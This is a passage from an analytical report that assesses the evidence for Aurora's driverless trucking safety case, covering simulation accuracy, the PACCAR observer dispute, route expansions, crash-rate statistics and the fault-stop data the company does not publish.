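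Aurora deliberately fills its test suite with rare and difficult events, so the tests are not representative of ordinary driving. This is a good way to find failures, but it means that the proportion of tests passed is not a rate per mile. Suppose a truck meets one kind of emergency every million miles and mishandles 1% of them, which is one failure every 100 million miles. If it also performs a routine task every ten miles and fails once in a million attempts, it would fail at that task every 10 million miles. The routine task would cause ten times as many failures, although the truck does far worse in tests of the emergency. To calculate the overall risk, Aurora would need to know how often each situation occurs, including situations that its engineers have not thought of.

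Finally, Aurora's engineers may have developed the software on the same tests they use to validate it. Beuse writes that the Aurora Driver has learned from millions of scenarios based on NHTSA's crash types, and he calls those crash types a core part of validation. The software could therefore do well on the tests without necessarily handling other situations well. Aurora could avoid this problem by keeping some scenarios from its developers until the final test, but it has not said whether it does.

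The totals do suggest that Aurora has broken its safety case into thousands of testable statements and can check a new release for old mistakes. A simulator can help developers find real errors even if it is not accurate enough to predict a crash rate. In the Michigan tests, for example, simulation revealed that Autoware.Universe stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem.

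Simulation can also estimate a crash rate, using a different method. Liu and colleagues built a model of ordinary traffic in which simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. They then made dangerous maneuvers by other vehicles more common and gave each resulting crash less weight to compensate. For example, if a dangerous maneuver happens 1,000 times as often as in real traffic, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. They estimated that Autoware.Universe would crash about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

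Aurora could use this method for a highway, but it would need an accurate model of how Texas drivers behave around heavy trucks. The Michigan model covers city streets. A match between simulated and real human crashes also does not prove that drivers would treat a driverless truck the same way.

### How well simulation predicts the road

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured how much a simulator can miss by driving a small robotic car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeating the same runs in simulation. On the harder course, a system with separate perception and planning software completed all eight simulated runs but failed in four of the eight real ones. It hit an obstacle in two of them and left the track in the other two.

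To find the cause, the researchers gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer depended on the sensors. The real car then completed all eight runs. The planner had been working properly. The failures came from perception errors that had not shown up in simulation, because the simulator supplied cleaner sensor data than the real car received.

The simulator was sometimes too pessimistic. A different system, which used a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, failed in all five simulated runs on the harder course and in none of the real ones. But in a room new to the system, it failed in all three real runs and in none of the simulated ones. Mixed reality, in which the real car drove while the researchers inserted virtual obstacles into its sensor data, matched the real results most closely. The system with separate parts again failed in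 four of eight runs and hit obstacles at the same place on the track.

The samples are small. If real and simulated runs were equally difficult, all four of the first system's failures would still occur in real runs about 4% of the time. A toy-sized car in a room is also very different from a loaded truck, and a company like Aurora should have much better sensor models. But the experiment shows why a planner needs tests with realistic perception errors. Aurora takes most of its perception tests from real recordings, which reduces this problem, but a fixed recording cannot show how a small error grows once the truck reacts to it.

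Research has not yet established how accurate a simulator must be. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues sorted the measurements in the 235 studies they reviewed into four groups: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one group, and three used all four. The team recommends that researchers run the same tests in simulation and in reality and publish how often the results disagree, with separate figures for tests that pass only in simulation and tests that pass only in reality. The first kind of disagreement is more dangerous because it gives false confidence.

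Paired tests can also improve an estimate of performance on the road. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, use the pairs to learn how closely simulated and real results agree, then use that relationship to add information from a large number of further simulations. The benefit depends on the correlation between the two sets of results, ρ. With *n* paired tests and *k* extra simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to the following fraction of what the real tests alone would give:

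1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)

For 1,000 road tests and a million extra simulations, the formula gives:

| Correlation between simulation and road | Equivalent number of road tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1,300 |
| 0.9 | about 5,200 |
| 0.99 | about 48,000 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, a million simulations add only as much information as about 4,200 more road tests. The method estimates averages, such as how close a truck usually comes to other vehicles. Luo and colleagues caution that developers must separately study rare, extreme outcomes, which matter most for fatal crashes.

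Aurora is well placed to run paired simulation and highway tests because its highway fault injections are planned and repeatable. Before each one, engineers could simulate the same fault on the same stretch of road and record the predicted result. If the truck never passed in simulation and then failed on the highway in 1,000 representative pairs, the rate of that error would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, for those faults and conditions.

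## Evidence from driverless operation since 2025

Driverless mileage is the most direct evidence of how safe Aurora's trucks are. Aurora's engineers choose which faults to inject and which crashes to simulate in tests, but in commercial service they control only when and where the trucks drive, not which faults occur or how other drivers behave. By mid-2026, the trucks had driven fewer than 500,000 driverless miles, and a person apparently sat in the driver's seat for nearly all of them.

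### The launch and its limits

In November 2022, Aurora planned to launch its trucking service by the end of 2024 (Aurora, 2022). It later moved the launch to April 2025 and planned to start with a single truck, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. Aurora expected to use about $180 million in cash each quarter, so waiting was expensive. The delay is mild evidence that the company took seriously its pledge to finish the safety case before launching, though it may have missed the date for other reasons.

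Aurora began driverless operation on April 27, 2025, after closing the safety case for the Dallas–Houston route. On May 1 it announced regular runs for two customers, Uber Freight and the trucking company Hirschbach. By then the trucks had driven 1,200 miles without a driver.

The service began within narrower limits than the company's safety report had outlined for the year. Aurora had listed operation in three states, at night and in light to medium rain. At first, the trucks drove without a human driver only between its south Dallas and north Houston terminals, during the day, in good weather and without strong winds.

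Starting small was sensible because a company needs no evidence for conditions in which its trucks never drive, but it also means the early record comes from relatively easy driving. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that bad weather constrained driverless operation in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Human truckers drive through much of that weather, so their crash rates include crashes that happen in it.

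During the first trips, an observer rode in the back of the cab when Aurora expected bad weather, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*. If the weather turned, the truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then switch to manual driving and finish the trip. An observer could get the truck off the shoulder much sooner than a crew driving out to it.

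### PACCAR's request for a person in the driver's seat

On May 16, 2025, 19 days after the launch, Urmson announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. PACCAR, the maker of Aurora's Peterbilt trucks, had requested this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Urmson said the evidence in the safety case showed the change was unnecessary, but he agreed to it out of respect for a long-standing partner. The observer would not operate the truck, and the Aurora Driver would still have to pull over by itself if something broke.

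PACCAR declined to comment to Axios, and Urmson did not name the parts in his post. The companies did not disclose whether any of the parts had failed in testing or what the person in the seat could do about a failure.

It is also unclear when PACCAR first objected. In the photographs Aurora supplied of the launch, someone had removed or covered the Peterbilt logo, which may mean that PACCAR had reservations before the first trip. On May 14, Bleecker Street Research suggested that the two companies disagreed about the timing of the launch. The firm is a short seller and stood to profit if Aurora's share price fell, but Urmson's announcement two days later lent this claim some support.

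The rate of badly handled faults is *f* × (1 − *d* × *e*), where *f* is the number of serious faults per mile, *d* is the share of those faults that the system detects, and *e* is the share of detected faults that it handles acceptably. PACCAR was probably better placed to judge *f*, because a truck maker should know how its parts hold up in durability tests. Aurora knew how its system responded when equipment failed, so it was better placed to judge *d* and *e*.

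If the truck handles 99% of a prototype part's faults correctly (*d* × *e* = 99%), it mishandles one every 100 million miles when the part fails once in a million miles, and one every million miles when the part fails once in 10,000. Most of Aurora's 2.7 million tests probably don't help determine which failure rate is closer to the truth, because a simulation cannot show how quickly a new steering or brake component wears out. Urmson also cited more than 6,000 driverless miles, but that is too few to rule out a part that fails every 2,000 miles on average.

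PACCAR may have been applying a general rule that someone must sit at the wheel of any truck with prototype parts, however well the automated system drives, rather than responding to a specific defect. It also had a brand to protect and might have faced lawsuits after a crash. PACCAR could have had good reasons to insist even if Aurora was right that the trucks were acceptably safe. The disagreement would be much more serious if PACCAR had seen a part fail and Aurora had assumed in its safety case that the part was reliable.

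Putting an observer in the seat is an odd remedy if the observer had no driving duties, because a person's presence does not stop a part from failing. An observer might notice a vibration or the hiss of an air leak that no health check covers. An observer who could also steer or brake would be the kind of backup that a driverless safety case is supposed to make unnecessary. Urmson's post describes what the observer would normally do, but not what the observer could do in an emergency.

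No outside party had to settle the disagreement between the two companies. Aurora told Axios that it owned and operated the trucks and had approved them for driverless operation itself. According to Urmson, Aurora gave way for the sake of the partnership but still considered its safety case sufficient.

The episode shows that an outsider can conclude little from the fact that a safety case is closed. Closure records Aurora's judgment that the evidence is sufficient or the remaining risk acceptable, but the trucks' manufacturer wanted a precaution that this judgment did not call for. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer would record such an objection in the safety case and answer it, for example with the durability record of the parts, the intervals between inspections and the results of tests with each part disabled. Aurora may have done this privately, but in public it answered a concern about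 hardware mainly by citing the number of tests it had run.

PACCAR was still cautious more than a year later. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, emphasized on July 28, 2026, that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Yet in Aurora's shareholder letter that February, PACCAR's chief technology officer, John Rich, had praised the Aurora Driver's performance and described plans to install a later version on PACCAR's assembly lines. PACCAR therefore seems to have been more concerned about the truck than about how the software drives.

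### Night, rain and longer routes

For each new route, software release or truck, Aurora has to update its safety case and set a standard for acceptable performance in the particular conditions. Aurora has not published those standards, so the last column of this table gives this report's judgment of what new evidence each change would reasonably require.

| Change | When | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
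| Night driving | July 2025 | Detection of unlit people and debris |
| Fort Worth to El Paso | October 2025 | Stopping places and recovery along 600 miles |
| Rain, fog and heavy wind | By February 2026 | Sensor range, braking distance and trailer stability |
| El Paso to Phoenix and back | By February 2026 | Traffic laws and road conditions in two more states |
| Dallas to Laredo and back | March 2026 | Driving through the Waco, Austin and San Antonio areas |
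| International LT trucks | July 2026 | Steering, brakes, sensors, computers and their backups |

Aurora (2025) announced the start of night driving in July 2025, when it had three driverless trucks. Lidar and radar work in the dark because they emit their own signals, but cameras capture less beyond the reach of the headlights. A truck that breaks down at night also depends more on its warning lights.

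Night driving made longer routes practical. The 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso take more than nine hours at 65 miles per hour, which barely fits into winter daylight in Texas. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) announced driverless service on this route in October, but only westbound. The company validated the eastbound direction in a later software release, along with both directions between El Paso and Phoenix. Validating each direction separately is careful practice because the two sides of a highway have different ramps and shoulders.

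The combined route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles and takes a truck over 15 hours. Federal rules generally limit a human driver to 11 hours of driving before a long rest. Aurora presents driving the route without that rest as a commercial advantage, but for the safety case, it means more can go wrong between inspections. A backup brake channel that fails without triggering a health check could stay broken for the whole trip.

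Aurora had planned to extend its operations to bad weather during 2025, but by autumn it expected to validate rain and heavy wind in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. In its February letter, the company announced that the trucks could drive without a human driver in rain, fog and heavy wind. In May, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promised another release for more severe rain and complex construction zones. Each extension changes the limits that the truck must recognize for itself, since a shower can become a downpour within a mile.

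Miles driven on dry roads are poor evidence of how well the trucks drive on wet ones. Aurora's trucks drove roughly 190,000 driverless miles between January and June 2026. If a tenth of those miles were in rain, the trucks drove about 19,000 miles in it. Even with no serious errors over that distance, the record would be compatible with one as often as every 6,300 miles.

Aurora has also been opening routes faster. It validated the Dallas–Laredo route, which is more than 400 miles long, within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. Five trucks each driving the route once a day would have covered about 84,000 miles in that time, with a 43% chance of never meeting a hazard that appears on average once in 100,000 miles. Aurora must therefore have relied heavily on simulation and on results from other roads.

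The company defends this by arguing that US interstates are similar. The argument is good for tasks such as keeping a lane or merging, which are much the same near Laredo as near Houston, but weaker for local features such as the Border Patrol checkpoint on the highway north of Laredo. Aurora could support the argument by publishing how often the software made errors during the first supervised weeks on each new route.

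Aurora originally planned to run trucks between its own terminals, where its staff could inspect and maintain them before and after each trip. It now wants to deliver directly to customers, which takes the trucks farther from the highway. For Detmar Logistics, its trucks carry sand for oil and gas wells along a 60-mile route in West Texas, with about 12 miles on surface streets. The safety case for such a route needs more evidence about intersections and pedestrians, and it must specify who inspects a truck at the customer's site.

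Detmar's sand also requires a different trailer. Aurora (2026) told investors in July that it had validated the trailer "with minimal integration work". A trailer's weight, brakes and center of gravity affect how a truck stops and whether it stays in line, so Aurora would have needed to repeat at least some of its emergency-stop tests.

Aurora has begun supervised trials at truck stops, where the staff fuel the truck and would eventually release it to continue its trip. The safety case would then have to cover mistakes by people Aurora does not employ, such as releasing a truck with the fuel hose still attached.

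California is the next large market. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Aurora had applied to begin the driver-aboard testing that California requires, so its permit is not an endorsement of its driverless safety case.

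### The first trucks without an observer

In July 2026 Aurora announced that it was again operating trucks with nobody behind the wheel. These trucks, which Aurora (2026) calls its second generation, are International LT Series tractors modified by Roush. Transport Topics reports that the company had 25 trucks in operation at the end of that month, only a handful of them Internationals. The older trucks presumably still carried observers, given PACCAR's position.

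Aurora resolved its problem with PACCAR by switching to International tractors. It bought the trucks and arranged their modification itself, so no manufacturing partner was asking for an observer. The switch does not show that the new truck's backup steering and brakes are more mature than the parts that worried PACCAR. Aurora says it completed its safety case process for the new truck, but outsiders cannot compare the durability evidence for the two designs.

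Volvo, Aurora's other main manufacturing partner, was also moving more slowly. In May 2025 it told Axios that it would remove the safety driver only after evaluating all factors. By February 2026 it had built its first trucks with Aurora's second-generation hardware, but it still had to validate the firmware required for driverless operation. It planned to begin driverless service in the first quarter of 2027. Both manufacturers may have stricter rules for a product they will build and sell in large numbers, but their caution is a reason to look closely at the modified Internationals.

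The new hardware should reduce some risks. FirstLight's longer range gives a truck traveling at 65 miles per hour about 34 seconds before it reaches a stationary object, more than twice as long as before. Aurora also improved the cleaning of its sensors and designed the hardware to last a million miles. Even a truck that drove 225,000 miles a year would need more than four years to reach that target, so Aurora must depend on accelerated tests in the meantime.

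Aurora changed the truck, the hardware and the software at about the same time, which limits the value of its earlier mileage. What the planner learned about merging traffic should largely carry over to the new truck, but the failure rate of a Peterbilt's steering motor does not. The trucks from which Aurora removed the observer therefore had the shortest road record.

### Miles with and without an observer

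Urmson told investors that the trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with no collisions attributed to the Aurora Driver. The press release from the same day gives only "hundreds of thousands" of miles, but the more precise figure fits the totals that Aurora had reported earlier:

| Date | Total driverless miles | Driverless trucks | Person in the driver's seat |
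|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2025 | 6,000 | Not stated | No |
| End of June 2025 | 20,000 | 3 | Yes |
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 | 5 | Yes |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | 10 in December, then fewer | Yes |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | Not stated | Yes |
| End of June 2026 | 440,000 | Not stated | Yes, except on any new trucks already in service |

Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) gives the October truck count. The trucks added about 70,000 miles between April and June, compared with 120,000 between January and April. Aurora had reduced the driverless fleet early in the year so it could use trucks to validate new routes and prepare for the new hardware.

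The last column is partly an inference. Aurora counts a mile as driverless if its system is responsible for the driving, even with an observer in the driver's seat, and it does not publish a separate total for trips without one. But as late as May 2026, the company described driverless operation "without a partner-requested observer" as something the new trucks would make possible. So perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of the 440,000 miles, or about 2%, were driven without anyone in the driver's seat.

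Miles driven with observers in the cab are almost as informative as miles with an empty cab if the observers never touched the controls. If they took over even a few times, some of those occasions might otherwise have ended in a crash. Aurora could settle the question by publishing the number of takeovers and the reason for each, but its shareholder letters of February and May 2026 do not include the number.

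### What the crash record can show

If a given kind of event has not occurred in 440,000 miles, the rule of three implies only that its rate is probably below about 6.8 per million miles. For the 6,000 miles before PACCAR's request, the limit is 500 per million miles.

Human drivers do much better than either limit. Federal statistics from the early 2020s imply that large trucks were involved in about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about 35 crashes with injuries and about 160 police-reported crashes of any severity. The table converts these rates to crashes per million miles and applies them to Aurora's mileage:

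| Type of crash | National rate per million miles | Expected in 440,000 miles | Chance of having none | Crash-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.017 | 0.007 | 99% | 180 million |
| With injuries | 0.35 | 0.15 | 86% | 9 million |
| Any police-reported | 1.6 | 0.7 | 50% | 2 million |

An average human-driven fleet would have had about an even chance of covering the distance Aurora's driverless trucks had driven by June without a police-reported crash. Aurora's record is therefore consistent with its trucks being much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. A very high crash rate is unlikely, because if the trucks had caused a collision every 50,000 miles on average, they would almost certainly have had at least one by June.

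The comparison is rough. Interstates have fewer crashes per mile than most other roads, and Aurora avoided bad weather for most of the first year. If the proper benchmark for its routes were half the national rate, human drivers would have had a 70% chance of a clean record. On the other hand, police reports miss many minor collisions that the sensors on Aurora's trucks would record.

A larger problem is that the word "attributed" in Aurora's statement does not rule out collisions that the company blamed on someone else, while the national rates include crashes regardless of fault. In the federal study of collisions between trucks and passenger vehicles, truck drivers caused 44%. If that share held for all police-reported truck crashes, truck drivers would have had about a 73% chance of causing none in 440,000 miles.

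Neither shareholder letter defines "attributed" or identifies who decides. The definition is especially important for fault management. A truck might brake hard for a harmless plastic bag and be hit from behind, or stop on the shoulder because of a false alarm and be hit by a drowsy driver. An investigator could reasonably blame the other driver in both cases, even though neither crash would have happened if Aurora's system had worked properly. Aurora could therefore report no attributed collisions even if errors like these made the road more dangerous.

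Crash reports filed with NHTSA give outsiders one independent check on Aurora's driverless record. The agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, regardless of fault, and publishes much of what they submit. Because the reports describe each crash and include whether the vehicle had an operator, a researcher could find every reported collision involving an Aurora truck without one and judge whether the truck contributed. The reports do not include mileage, so calculating a crash rate would still require Aurora's figures.

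Aurora could learn more from its supervised trucks, which have driven much farther. By the end of April 2026 the company had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles, only about 7% of them driverless. At the national rate for large trucks, that distance would produce about eight police-reported crashes. A count of all Aurora's collisions over those miles would be much more informative than a count of zero over 440,000 miles, although analysts would have to allow for crashes that the operators prevented.

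A larger fleet will change the statistics quickly. Aurora estimates that each of its driverless trucks for the carrier Werner is on pace to drive more than 225,000 miles a year. At that rate, 200 trucks would drive 45 million miles a year. They would need about ten weeks to drive 9 million miles and four years to drive 180 million.

Those distances also assume no injury crashes, which is unlikely even for a very safe fleet. If Aurora's trucks had injury crashes at half the rate of human drivers, they would have only about a 20% chance of driving 9 million miles without one. After a crash, analysts would need more miles to show that the trucks were safer. They would also need to evaluate the trucks separately after each major software or hardware change, because a long record with old software can hide a problem in the latest version.

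### Fault stops and roadside recoveries

Crashes are too rare to show how well fault management works. Faults should be more common, so more useful evidence would be the number of unplanned stops, the cause of each, where the truck stopped and how long it waited for help. Aurora's shareholder letters include none of this information. They report that every driverless load arrived on time, but a truck with two hours to spare could still be on time after a long wait on the shoulder.

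The warning-light waiver provides some indirect evidence. Aurora's trucks had their warning lights on for nearly ten hours in more than 500,000 miles. Most of those miles must have come from supervised trucks, because Aurora's driverless mileage rose by only about 150,000 over roughly the same three months.

Ten hours of flashing lights could come from 20 half-hour stops, or one every 25,000 miles, or from five two-hour stops, or one every 100,000 miles. A fleet driving 45 million miles a year would stop about five times a day at the higher rate and slightly more than once a day at the lower one. These estimates are rough because some of the stops may have had nothing to do with a fault, and a supervised truck may get moving again sooner because an operator is on board.

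Even the lower rate would require a large recovery operation. On the 600 miles between Fort Worth and El Paso, a crew could be an hour or more from a stopped truck. Aurora could reduce the risk by stationing crews along the route or by making its hardware more reliable, which it says is a main aim of the second-generation kit.

### Safety performance indicators

Aurora's safety report lists the kinds of data that the company may use to calculate its safety performance indicators:

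| Data about the truck | Data about the company |
|---|---|
| Results of scenario tests | Property damage |
| Performance of basic driving tasks | Inspection and maintenance results |
| Speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | How well staff carry out operations |
| Distance from other road users | Measures of safety culture |
| Failures, faults and the system's responses | |
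| Reaction times | |

These measurements accumulate much faster than crashes, so their rates can be estimated from fewer miles. If an Aurora truck brakes hard once every 5,000 miles, the fleet would have done so about 88 times in 440,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At that rate, the new International trucks would brake hard about ten times in 50,000 miles, which 25 trucks each driving 4,000 miles a week would cover in half a week. If they braked hard 20 times instead, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance, and Aurora would have good reason to investigate.

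A safety indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. Engineers could reduce hard braking by making the truck less cautious, but that would increase the risk. Aurora therefore needs to track hard braking together with the distance to other vehicles, and to check against its own incidents whether more hard braking or shorter distances usually precede a collision.

Aurora's safety report gives no values or limits for the indicators. The company gives investors its driverless mileage, on-time record and count of attributed collisions, and it reports crashes to regulators when the law requires it. In July 2025 it also launched Aurora Driver Live, a public livestream from its trucks. Viewers can see how a truck handles ordinary traffic, but they would need to watch for a very long time to see a serious fault, and video of the road does not show failed health checks.

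The most useful fault management indicator for Aurora to publish would be the rate of unplanned minimal risk maneuvers. Aurora claims in its safety case that these are "sufficiently infrequent", so it must have some way to judge their frequency. Quarterly figures for each type of truck, with separate totals for trips with and without an observer, would show whether the Internationals are more reliable than the Peterbilts they are replacing.
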